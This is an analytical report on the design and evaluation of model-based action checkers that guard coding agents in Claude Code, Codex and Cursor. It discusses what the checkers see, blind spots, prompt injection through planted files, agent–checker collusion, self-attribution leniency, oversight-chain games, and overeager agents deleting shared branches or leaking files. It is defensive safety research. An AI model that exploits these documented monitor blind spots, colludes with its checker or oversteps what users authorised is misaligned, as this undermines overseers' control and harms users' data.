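The products also differ in how much information the agent gets when an action is blocked. Codex passes on the reviewer's reasons, while recent versions of Claude Code, in most sessions, return only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". The fixed text gives the agent less help in finding a safe alternative, but also less information about how to make the same action look acceptable.

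In both products, the user can ask for a denied action to be retried. In Codex, the user's approval covers one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer still checks it. The reviewer model reads the approval but can deny the action again if its policy does not allow users to override that kind of denial.

### Checking only what leaves the sandbox

Claude Code's auto mode works with or without a sandbox. Codex Auto-review depends on one, because it reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox's limits. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, the sandbox was the only check on 93%.

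How much that matters depends on what the sandbox permits. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a built-in profile for working on a project:

- The agent can change files in the project, except for Git's own records and Codex's settings.
- It can read most files on the computer, including some that may contain passwords.
- It has no network access.

An agent could therefore read a password without review but couldn't directly send it anywhere. It could still do other harm. OpenAI's example is an agent that alters a locally installed tool that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox.

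With this profile, deleting branches from the shared server would require a review because it needs the network. Deleting a branch on the user's own machine would probably require one too, because it changes Git's records. The sandbox would then send both kinds of deletion to the reviewer, which would have to distinguish the harmless reading of "clean up old branches" from the dangerous one.

When too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI advises adjusting the sandbox, for example by adding a specific folder where the agent may write. It warns against allowing every command that starts with "python", because such a rule can remove the boundary the reviewer is meant to protect.

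Cursor combines the two approaches. According to its *Auto-review Run Mode*, a shell command, web request or call to an external tool runs at once if it is on the user's list of allowed actions. If it isn't listed but can run in the sandbox, it runs there. Everything else goes to the checker, which can allow the call, tell the agent to try another approach or ask the user. On systems where the sandbox isn't available, all unlisted calls go straight to the checker, so an agent doing the same work can rely on the checker much more on one computer than on another. Cursor calls the feature a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

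Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the checker they describe blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. OpenAI's reviewer denied about 1%. Each sandbox lets a different set of actions run unreviewed, so the two models judge different mixes of actions, and the difference in rates doesn't show that either is stricter.

A sandbox also limits the damage a command can do when the fixed rules wrongly let it through. In Codex, an ordinary command that no model reviews runs with limited access. In Claude Code without a sandbox, a command let through by a user's allow rule runs with all the access the user gave the agent. The sandbox doesn't protect against the Codex reviewer wrongly approving a request, because approval lets the action go beyond the sandbox's limits.

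### Keeping the agent from persuading the checker

An agent that has decided to delete the branches might also write that the user had implicitly approved this, and a checker that read the explanation could accept it. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's prose before the checker reads the session. It also removes the results of the agent's actions, such as the contents of web pages, because an attacker could have planted instructions in them. In the March design, the checker read only the user's messages and the agent's actions.

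Anthropic compared this with two alternatives. When it also showed the checker the agent's prose and the results, the checker did worse on a set of overeager actions. Anthropic thinks that a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. When it showed the checker only the actions, without the user's messages, the miss rate was the lowest of the three, but the checker blocked things that users had plainly asked for, since it couldn't see the requests that authorised them.

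Anthropic gave no figures for this comparison, and its published set of real overeager actions contains only 52 cases, so a small difference between variants would mean little. The result also comes from only one model. It is reasonable evidence for hiding the agent's prose from that checker, but weaker evidence that every checker should see as little.

A clear drawback of hiding results is that the checker can't see where a detail in a command came from. In another of Anthropic's logged incidents, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the jobs on a shared cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If the command includes the job name "abc123", which the user never mentioned, the checker can't tell whether the agent found the name in the cluster's records or invented it. In the branch session, the checker can likewise read the agent's text pattern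 but not the list of branches that matched it. If the user had asked the agent to delete all branches whose work was already in the main version, the checker couldn't have confirmed that the selected branches met that description.

Anthropic later added a rule for one version of this problem, in which an agent stores a folder's location under a short name and then issues a command to delete whatever the name refers to. If the location came only from an earlier result, which the checker isn't shown, the checker blocks the deletion. The agent can try again with the full location written out. The checker can then identify the folder to be deleted, but it still can't tell whether the agent found the right one.

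The checker can read a script that the agent wrote during the session, because writing it was one of the actions the checker is shown, but it normally can't read a script that was already in the project. Whether a command to run a script is safe depends on what the script contains, so Gomes and McPeak gave Cursor's checker tools for opening and searching project files. With these tools, the checker might also read text that an attacker had planted in one of those files.

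OpenAI also shows its reviewer more than Anthropic does. The reviewer in Codex typically sees the agent's visible updates and the results of relevant actions, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. In the branch session, those results would include the list of branches, so the reviewer could read it.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without the model's check | Read-only actions, most edits in the project folder, actions that match the user's narrower allow rules | Actions that the sandbox permits | Actions that the user has listed or that can run in the sandbox |
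| Starting material for the checker | User's messages, project instructions, actions other than read-only lookups | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant actions and their results | User's current request and custom instructions |
| Looks up more information | Claude Code supplies a few facts | Reviewer can, but rarely does | Checker can read project files |

Withholding results from the checker doesn't protect the agent, which still reads them. Anthropic runs a separate scan on incoming results and adds a warning if something looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. An attacker would have to get past the scan and also steer the agent into an action the checker accepts.

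The checker can also be shown text written by outsiders. Claude Code ignores auto mode settings stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could include settings that grant exceptions. But the checker reads CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that often comes with a project. This lets a team write "never force push" once and have the rule apply to both the agent and the checker. It also means users should read this file before working on a stranger's project.

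### Adding facts without adding the agent's account

Since March, Anthropic has given the checker more context, largely in response to simulated attacks by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety. It has not restored the material it removed. Anthropic says the main remedy was to give the checker more information about the environment it was protecting.

The Git command `git reset --hard` discards changes that the programmer hasn't committed. It can destroy a day's work or, if there are no such changes, do no harm, and the command is identical in both cases. Claude Code now runs `git status` before such a command and shows the checker whether there are uncommitted changes. The program collects this information itself, so the agent can't misreport it.

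In August Anthropic announced that, before an upload, the checker now also considers repository visibility, meaning whether a project's online copy is public or private. Uploading code to the team's private copy is routine, but uploading the same code to a public one could be a leak.

Its October configuration guide shows that the checker has less certain information about whether a project is public than about the state of unsaved work. The checker treats a project as private unless the project's address or name suggests otherwise or the checker has read evidence that it is public. A message from the user counts as evidence, but anything the agent looks up doesn't, because the checker isn't shown the results. The checker could therefore treat a public project with an ordinary name as private and allow confidential material into it. Passwords and personal data have more protection, because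 a project being private isn't enough to make it an acceptable place for them.

Organisations can also describe their systems to the checker in plain sentences, for example by saying which servers belong to the company and which hold production data. Anthropic says listing an organisation's code-hosting accounts and main internal services removes the most common false alarms. By default, the checker trusts only the project folder and the servers linked to it when the session began. If the agent links a new server during the session, the checker treats it as external.

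### Handoffs between agents

Agents can divide a task by starting other agents, called subagents. This creates a problem for a checker that relies on the user's messages, because a subagent gets its instructions from the main agent. Suppose the main agent in the branch session told a subagent to delete twelve named branches from the server. A checker reading the subagent's session would find a clear, specific request where the user's message normally appears, and the deletion would look authorised.

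Anthropic now checks a subagent's work at three points:

1. Before the subagent starts, the checker compares the delegated task with what the user asked for. It can still see here that deleting twelve branches was the main agent's idea.
2. While the subagent works, the checker judges its actions under the same rules as the main agent's.
3. When the subagent finishes, the checker reviews its whole history of actions. If something looks wrong, Claude Code adds a warning to the results that it passes to the main agent.

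Anthropic's engineers described the first of these checks in March, but according to the September documentation, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 didn't evaluate the task before the subagent started. The check may therefore be newer than it seems, and people using older versions may not have it.

The check at the end is meant to catch a subagent that received a legitimate task but read planted instructions while doing it. It leads to a warning rather than a block because the subagent has already acted. Agents can also influence each other through messages they send while working, and in more recent versions the checker reviews these messages before delivery.

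### Judging single actions or whole trajectories

The review of a finished subagent judges a trajectory, the whole sequence of an agent's steps. The other checks in these three products judge one action at a time, even when the checker reads earlier steps for context. Judging an action before it runs lets the checker prevent it.

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up through steps that each look acceptable. An agent might copy a confidential file into the project for reference and, an hour later, upload the project as the user asked. Anthropic has a rule against including sensitive files in an upload unless the user named both the file and the destination. But the checker has to connect the upload with the earlier copy, and someone had to anticipate this pattern to write the rule. A reviewer reading the whole session could notice a pattern that no rule describes, though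 perhaps only after the upload.

Scores for the two kinds of check aren't interchangeable. In one of their tests, Trębacz and colleagues counted a dangerous trajectory as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it. If a trajectory contains three dangerous actions and the reviewer catches each independently with probability 60%, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.4³ = 94%. This would be a fair measure of protection if only the third action did damage. If the first action did the damage, the reviewer would have a 60% chance of preventing it.

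False alarms add up over a session in the same way. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and 50 checked actions, again assuming independence, a harmless session has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Users judge a checker by how often it disturbs a session, so a rate per action can understate how intrusive it feels. Gomes and McPeak report that in Cursor, the checker blocks 4% of reviewed actions and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. Many blocks never reach the user, because the agent finds another way.

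Anthropic notes that an action checker can catch a model that hides bad reasoning if the model's action breaks a rule. But the checker never reads the reasoning, which might reveal a problem even when the actions look harmless. Trębacz and colleagues likewise call for separate monitoring of the agent's reasoning. Such monitoring can run after the agent acts if someone can still repair the damage, but a command that permanently deletes the team's branches has to be checked before it runs.

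## Choosing which model does the checking

Once a developer has decided which actions to check and what the checker reads, the remaining choice is the model itself. At its release, OpenAI's Auto-review ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose model, at a low reasoning setting. Developers have at least five kinds of model to choose from:

| Checker | Cost and delay | In its favour | Against it |
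|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the agent | Similar to the agent's | Understands commands and requests as well as the agent does | May repeat the agent's mistakes |
| Stronger model | Highest | Should miss less | May not exist if the agent already runs on the best model |
| Weaker or older model | Usually lower | Less able to pursue hidden goals | Likely to miss more |
| Another developer's model | Varies | Different training | A second company receives the session's contents |
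| Small specialised classifier | Lowest | Fast enough to run on every action | Needs labelled examples, and may struggle with vague requests |

Delay adds up over a session. In a hypothetical session with 50 checked actions, a strong model that takes 6 seconds per verdict adds 5 minutes of waiting, while a small model that takes 1 second adds 50 seconds.

Choosing a more skilled checker often means choosing a less independent one. The agent usually runs on one of the best models available, so a checker of similar skill will often be the same model or a closely related one.

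### The case for a strong checker

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user intended. They give no figures, so it is hard to say how much worse a cheaper model would be. Both skills matter, but most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging the user's consent rather than overlooking the danger.

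Strength isn't the same as size, though. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) tested 24 openly available models on 1,375 short programs. The models had between 0.36 billion and 32 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers). Of the programs, 172 contained a deliberate backdoor, meaning code that passes the visible tests but fails on a hidden input. Jha scored each model on how well it ranked backdoored programs above honest ones, counting only the part of the ranking with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. On this scale, random guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

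The scores ranged from 0.028 to 0.803. One of the largest models, OLMo-2-32B, scored only 0.166, while a model with 24 billion parameters scored 0.407. Six prompts given to the same model produced scores from 0.069 to 0.228, so a developer may gain more from rewriting the checker's instructions than from replacing the model. These programs have a known correct label, and the checker doesn't have to interpret a user's wishes, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model can judge whether an action was authorised.

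A small specialised classifier is the cheapest option, but it may work less well on agents other than the one it was trained on. Jha cites work by Pinto in which monitors trained to spot sabotage did not transfer well from one family of models to another. A developer who upgrades the agent would therefore have to retest the classifier.

### How often models make the same mistake

A checker from another developer would be a good choice if its mistakes were unrelated to the agent's. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes are related, using two public collections of multiple-choice results that covered several hundred models. For every pair of models, they measured how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

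When two models on the Helm leaderboard both answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. This leaderboard covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. When 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, their departures from human ratings were also strongly correlated.

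Changing developer helped less than one might hope. The researchers fitted a regression to estimate what made pairs agree. On Helm, it predicts 60.2% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 62.4% if they come from the same company. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average and come from different companies, the prediction is

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 = 73.7%.

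On Helm, accuracy increased agreement between two models more than sharing a developer did. Origin mattered more on Hugging Face, where sharing a company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by another 7.6. Models that shared neither still agreed at about three times the chance rate.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark the answers of others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A checker could likewise approve a mistake it shares with the agent, or block a sound action that is beyond its own ability.

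Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose that two checkers each give the right verdict on 90% of actions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of actions. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means they are identical. (The full measure also takes into account how much probability each model gives to each answer.)

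In one study, 9 models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One version of Qwen2.5 marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen2.5 model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, similarity to the judge still correlated with higher marks, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge.

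Researchers compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. A developer who insists on a highly capable checker may therefore have fewer independent ones to choose from.

These models are now old, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

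### What carries over to judging actions

Exam questions have several wrong answers, but a checker can only allow or block an action, so two checkers that are both wrong about an action must have given the same verdict. The measure that Kim and colleagues used would therefore always be 100%. For a pair of checkers, it matters whether they are wrong about the same actions, which the similarity score from Goel and colleagues can measure. But Goel and colleagues didn't apply it to actions, and no model in these studies had to decide whether a user had consented to something.

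Jha's test is closer to a checker's actual job, since each program either had a backdoor or didn't. The better checkers agreed more, mainly because they found the same backdoors. The weaker ones disagreed because they made different mistakes. So low agreement between two checkers can mean that both are bad, and a developer who picks checkers because they disagree may end up with worse protection.

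Jha also kept one checker fixed and paired it with equally skilled partners, some from the same pretraining lineage (models descended from the same original training) and some from another. Partners from another lineage did no better. The difference was 0.008 in favor of the same lineage, well within chance. Jha worked alone, tested one kind of task, and couldn't rule out a small benefit from using another lineage. An earlier version of the study, with 22 models, had found that shared lineage made checkers agree more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after Jha added two more models. Lineage may still matter, particularly for the strongest models, which Jha didn't test.

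Errors can also come from what the checkers read. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) reports that, in tests on payment approvals, false evidence led checkers to approve fraud only when they read it. This held for both small models and leading commercial ones. Replacing one company's model with another's does little if both would read the same false record. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) similarly concludes that, for failures that appear only when someone compares several sessions, the monitor is limited by the evidence it gets rather than by its capability.

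### Whether a model goes easy on its own work

The agent's own model may also be lenient towards actions it took itself. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with tasks that included writing code, handling email and using a computer. They kept the action the same and changed where it appeared. In the baseline, the model read the action in a new conversation, as material from a user. In the other conditions, the action appeared as something the model had just produced, and the model rated it in the same response or the next one.

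For code, the researchers could compare the ratings with test results. In a new conversation, the model rated correct code above faulty code in 99% of random pairs. When the model rated code it had just written, this fell to 92% if the rating came in the next response and 89% if it came in the same one. The ratings of faulty code rose more than those of correct code, which is the opposite of what a safety check needs. In another setting, a model was five times more likely to approve code that had followed a planted instruction. One model sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had leaked them itself.

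Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably help. The effect came mostly from where the action appeared in the conversation, not from the model knowing who the author was. Explicitly telling the model that it had written the code changed the average rating by no more than about half a point out of 10.

The fix is to put the action and the relevant history into a new conversation. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question, because the system can't reuse what it computed in the agent's session. Codex and Claude Code already make the decision in a separate model call, so the largest effects that Khullar and colleagues measured shouldn't apply to them directly.

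The finding also affects testing. When the code came from another model, the ratings were equally accurate in both positions. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent only on stored examples could therefore measure 99% and get 89% in use. The researchers used simple prompts and short tasks, so the size of the effect in a long session is uncertain.

It is less clear whether any leniency remains once the action is in a new conversation. In a LessWrong discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, one of the researchers guessed that baseline ratings change little between a model's own work and another's. Tests of authorship labels fit this guess. In *The Quiet Bundling*, coding agents graded 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned author names and showed no meaningful preference for their own company's name. According to *Section 4b*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on its model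 Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, favoured them more.

However, changing a label doesn't change the work, and judges may prefer their own family's work whatever its label. *AgentLens* (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the same pairs of coding sessions, with one session from each model in every pair. The judges chose different winners in 23% of comparisons. Each preferred its own family's agent in 18% of comparisons and the other's in 5%. Half of this bias came from ratings of how pleasant the agent was to work with. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) found that all four of its judges favoured their own model family when scoring customer-service conversations, though GPT-5 did so least.

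A preference between two acceptable pieces of work matters less for a checker, because it compares one action with what the user authorised. But if the agent and checker share the same taste, a more thorough clean-up than the user authorised might look reasonable to both. Starting a new conversation wouldn't remove this error, because it would come from their shared taste rather than from the checker's loyalty to the agent.

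### When the checker is weaker than the agent

A weaker model costs less and might be easier to trust. Researchers in AI control, the study of how to safely use models that may be working against their users, often assume the monitor is too weak to pursue hidden goals of its own. But a stronger agent might get dangerous work past such a monitor.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate this risk. They set models against each other in four games, each between a Guard, which tries to catch wrongdoing, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it:

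- Mafia: villagers try to identify a hidden killer through discussion.
- Debate: a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- Backdoor Code: a reviewer looks for a hidden flaw in a program.
- Wargames: a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

The researchers used Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

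1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Each model had a general rating, based on public votes about its answers, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 game in 11. The researchers fitted lines to show how skill in each role changed with general ability. In Debate, more capable models were better at judging but no better at deceiving. In Backdoor Code, Houdini ratings rose faster than Guard ratings.

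The lines let them model a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted one and oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Using their formula, suppose that the final model is 400 points stronger than the first Guard and that skill in both roles rises one point for each point of general ability:

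| Steps in the chain | Guard and Houdini equal at the same ability | Guard 400 points ahead at the same ability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

If the Guard has no advantage in the game, extra steps only add chances to fail. If catching is easier than hiding, one extra step helps, but further steps undo some of the gain.

For a gap of 400 points, the researchers estimated the best achievable success rate at 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The researchers calculated all four figures from fitted lines and did not run the chains. The Backdoor Code estimate looks pessimistic compared with the games themselves, in which even the strongest Houdinis did not clearly exceed a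 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

The chain is meant to build trust in stronger models, so the estimates don't show what happens when several checkers review one action. A single checker weaker than its agent corresponds to one step of the chain. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the researchers told the Houdinis to deceive the Guard, whereas an overeager agent isn't trying to hide anything. The results matter most for misaligned models, and they suggest choosing tasks where bad behavior is easier to catch than to hide before considering how many levels to add.

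### Collusion and monitors of a different kind

If an agent had goals of its own, a second copy of the same model might share them and approve actions that served them. A reader raised this concern with an OpenAI researcher who works on after-the-fact monitoring of the company's own coding agents. The researcher agreed that OpenAI should watch for collusion and measure it, but thought that on balance the most powerful models were still the right monitors for now, partly because the misbehaviour the company mostly sees is an obsession with finishing the task. The researcher added that OpenAI runs several monitors on each session, including older models.

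Adding older models is a sensible hedge, because a new model and an old one are less likely to share a goal that appeared only in recent training. The older model must still be good enough to notice problems. A small model trained to imitate the new one would be a poorer hedge, since it might have picked up the same goal. Some failures that look like collusion don't require a shared goal, as Khullar and colleagues point out about their own results.

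The blog post *You've got it* objects more broadly to having one Claude model check another, because both have the same idea of what good work looks like. It contrasts this with a system on the F-16 fighter jet that watches for the ground, takes over when a crash is imminent, usually because the pilot has blacked out, and then hands back control. An automatic defibrillator similarly looks only for particular heart rhythms. Each device does a specific job rather than acting as a less skilled pilot or cardiologist.

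The comparison correctly explains why those devices are useful, and it is as much an argument against using another developer's language model as against using the same one. But the devices work because the danger produces a signal they can measure. No instrument can detect whether "clean up old branches" included the shared server. Deciding that requires interpreting the words, which at present only a person or a language model can do.

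A fixed program can check some parts of an agent's work, such as whether a command would delete anything on the server or whether a payment goes to the account on record. In Zanolini's tests, adding a program that compared the fields of a payment corrected a weakness in a group of twelve language-model checkers, because persuasive text has no effect on such a program. A developer can use this kind of check wherever the danger is measurable and keep the language model for questions of meaning.

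### A rule for each cause of dangerous actions

The best choice of checker depends on which cause the developer is most worried about:

- Overeager behaviour: use the most capable model that the budget and the acceptable delay allow, in a separate conversation. It can be the same model as the agent. The hard part is reading the user's authorisation, and the evidence that stronger models do this better is more direct than the evidence for changing developers.
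- Honest mistakes: improve the facts before changing the model. A checker that doesn't know a colleague is still using a branch will probably approve its deletion whoever made the model. If two models do equally well in tests, prefer the one whose errors overlap less with the agent's.
- Prompt injection: choose the model that best resists planted instructions in tests, and don't infer this from its size. In Zanolini's tests, three leading commercial models ignored instructions to block correct payments in all but one case, while small models and one large open model followed them. A specialised classifier can also scan incoming text cheaply.
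- A misaligned model: don't rely on another copy of the agent's model alone. Add an older model or another developer's, provided it catches enough in tests, and put fixed limits on any action whose damage would be unacceptable if every model approved it.

One checker usually has to deal with all four causes. For most coding agents, the recorded incidents come from overeager actions and honest mistakes, so a strong model in a separate conversation is a reasonable default. Paying for a second model of different origin is most justified for actions that nobody could undo, such as deleting a production database.

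## Measuring how often the checker is wrong

A developer can compare checkers only by running them on actions for which someone already knows the right verdict. The developer has to define what counts as a dangerous action, collect cases, label them, run the whole pipeline on them, count the mistakes, and state how uncertain the counts are. Readers can't see a weakness in an early step from the miss rate alone, so the rate means little without an account of how the developer measured it.

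### Deciding what counts as dangerous

A definition is good enough when two careful people who apply it separately give nearly all cases the same label. "An action that could do harm" fails, because almost any command could. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an overeager action as one that the user did not authorise, explicitly or implicitly, and that either changes something or reads from a sensitive place the testers listed beforehand, such as the folder that holds login keys.

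In the session where a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", listing the branches doesn't count as overeager, because the command changes nothing and reads nothing sensitive. Deleting them from the shared server does count if the request didn't authorise it. The only imprecise word in the definition is "implicitly", so most disagreement will be about how to apply it. Testers can reduce that disagreement by writing down rulings before they label anything, for example that a general request to tidy up never covers a shared server.

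This definition also gives a deleted scratch file the same weight as a deleted database. In a later review of real sessions, Anthropic scored actions from 0 to 10 on two scales, one for how severe the harm was and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 was a reversible change confined to the user's own workspace, 7 was something like deleting rows from a production database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. Testers can use scores like these to report the miss rate for severe actions separately.

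### Collecting and labelling cases

Real examples of dangerous actions are scarce, because an agent has to attempt one in a real session and someone has to notice. In March 2026 Anthropic had 52 real examples of overeager actions, each of which an employee had refused or a later review had flagged. This method misses dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may also be the hardest for a checker to catch.

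Synthetic cases are plentiful, but whoever writes them decides how hard they are. If every harmless case looks obviously harmless, a checker that reacts to the word "delete" will score well. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) therefore includes harmless actions that resemble dangerous ones, such as a trial run that deletes nothing or a note that quotes a delete command. Its 2,643 cases are all synthetic, and Beno works for Agent Approve, which is developing a product of this kind.

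Beno also took precautions that any tester could copy. One model wrote and labelled the cases, and a second model labelled them again from a written rulebook without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 99.9% of the labels, but that is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because language models often make the same mistakes. Before running any checker, Beno also set aside 1,108 cases as a holdout, which nobody uses while adjusting the system. Beno kept all variations on a scenario together when splitting the cases, so the holdout contained no near-copies of the development cases.

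Testing whether a checker judges consent correctly requires cases in which the same operation is permitted in one context and forbidden in another. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, wrote 50 scenarios, each with one operation in four contexts, two in which the user had permission and two in which they didn't. A refund, for example, is allowed while a manager's delegation is active and forbidden after the manager withdraws it. A checker that always allows or always blocks gets exactly half of these cases right, and so does one that has only learned that refunds are risky. An equivalent test for the branch session would give the checker the same deletion command twice, once after "clean up old branches" and once after a message that named the branches and the server.

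Three people with security experience independently labelled the 200 contexts and all agreed on 186. They discussed the other 14 and overturned the majority label in 3. A single labeller would therefore have made some mistakes, even though the contexts were written to have a clear answer.

Raw agreement can flatter labellers when most cases are harmless. Qu and colleagues had two people label 50 agent runs, and they agreed on 88%. One had marked 15 runs as overeager and the other 19, so they would have agreed on about 55% by chance. The usual correction, known as Cohen's kappa, gives

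(0.88 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.73,

where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These two people could also see the verdict of the automatic judge whose accuracy they were checking. That may have pulled their labels towards it, and hiding the verdict would have cost nothing.

### Letting a model do the labelling

People can't label hundreds of thousands of actions, so testers often have a model do it. Its mistakes then distort the measured rate, but a tester who knows how often it errs can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from 1978. Applied to dangerous actions, it uses three numbers:

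- *r*, the share of all the actions that the model labels dangerous
- *d*, the share of truly dangerous actions that it labels dangerous
- *h*, the share of truly harmless actions that it labels harmless

The corrected share of dangerous actions is (*r* + *h* − 1) / (*d* + *h* − 1).

Suppose a model labels 3% of the actions a checker allowed as dangerous, and that *d* is 90% and *h* is 98%. The corrected share is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.88, or about 1.1%. The uncorrected figure is more than two and a half times as high because harmless actions are so common that mislabeling 2% of them produces more false labels than there are dangerous actions.

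For the same reason, the correction is sensitive to small errors in *h*. If *h* were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected share would be zero. People therefore have to label many harmless cases by hand to estimate *h* precisely. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in *d* and *h* as well as in *r*. Some published intervals leave out part of this uncertainty, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to state which kinds of randomness their intervals cover.

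The formula also assumes that the labelling model is as accurate on the actions being measured as it was on the hand-labelled ones. This may not hold if the labelling model and the checker tend to make the same mistakes. The labelling model will then overlook many of the actions that the checker missed, and the checker will look better than it is.

### Running everything the user will run

The test should include every part that affects the verdict in real use: the fixed rules, each stage of the checker, any step that shortens long inputs, and the program that reads the checker's answer. Testing the model alone can miss failures in the other parts.

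Jing and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to give its verdict in a structured format, along with the policy requirements and supporting evidence. In one run, the system stopped all 80 forbidden requests, but the model had correctly denied only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, its answer didn't fit the format, and the program blocked the action because it couldn't read a verdict. The same fault blocked legitimate requests, and only 10 of the 80 permitted ones went through. When the researchers forced the output into the right format, 71 permitted requests went through and the system still stopped every forbidden one. A tester who counts unreadable answers separately from denials will find this kind of fault immediately.

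Long inputs can cause the opposite error. Beno tried cutting actions longer than 16 kibibytes (about 16,000 characters) down to their opening part. For ten models, the catch rate on these actions fell from 100% to 65%. There were only 20 such actions, but the cause is clear. The models couldn't judge text they never received, so switching models would not have helped.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether testers count comparisons with single rules or whole actions. Beno's system compares each action with 23 rules that can block it or send it to the user. With one-sentence rules, eight leading models raised a false alarm on 1.2% to 2.7% of comparisons with a rule that didn't apply. But one false alarm is enough to interrupt the user, and these models interrupted 12% to 32% of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to the rules greatly reduced the interruptions. One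 model, Jev 1.14, went from interrupting 77 of 252 harmless actions to interrupting 12.

### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Anthropic tested its checker, then running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of cases. The first was 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, which it used to measure false alarms. The second was the 52 real overeager actions. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, for example by sending sensitive files to an outside address, many of them disguised. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals calculated from Anthropic's figures:

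| | False alarms, real calls (10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, synthetic leaks (1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% (8.0–9.1%) | 6.6% (about 2–18%) | 1.8% (1.1–2.8%) |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% (0.3–0.5%) | 17% (9–30%) | 5.7% (4.4–7.3%) |

The second stage, which reasons about whatever the first stage flagged, removed about 95% of the false alarms but also let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it deserves more weight than the 5.7% because it comes from actions an agent really attempted.

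A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. For a measured rate *p* in *n* cases, a common version, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

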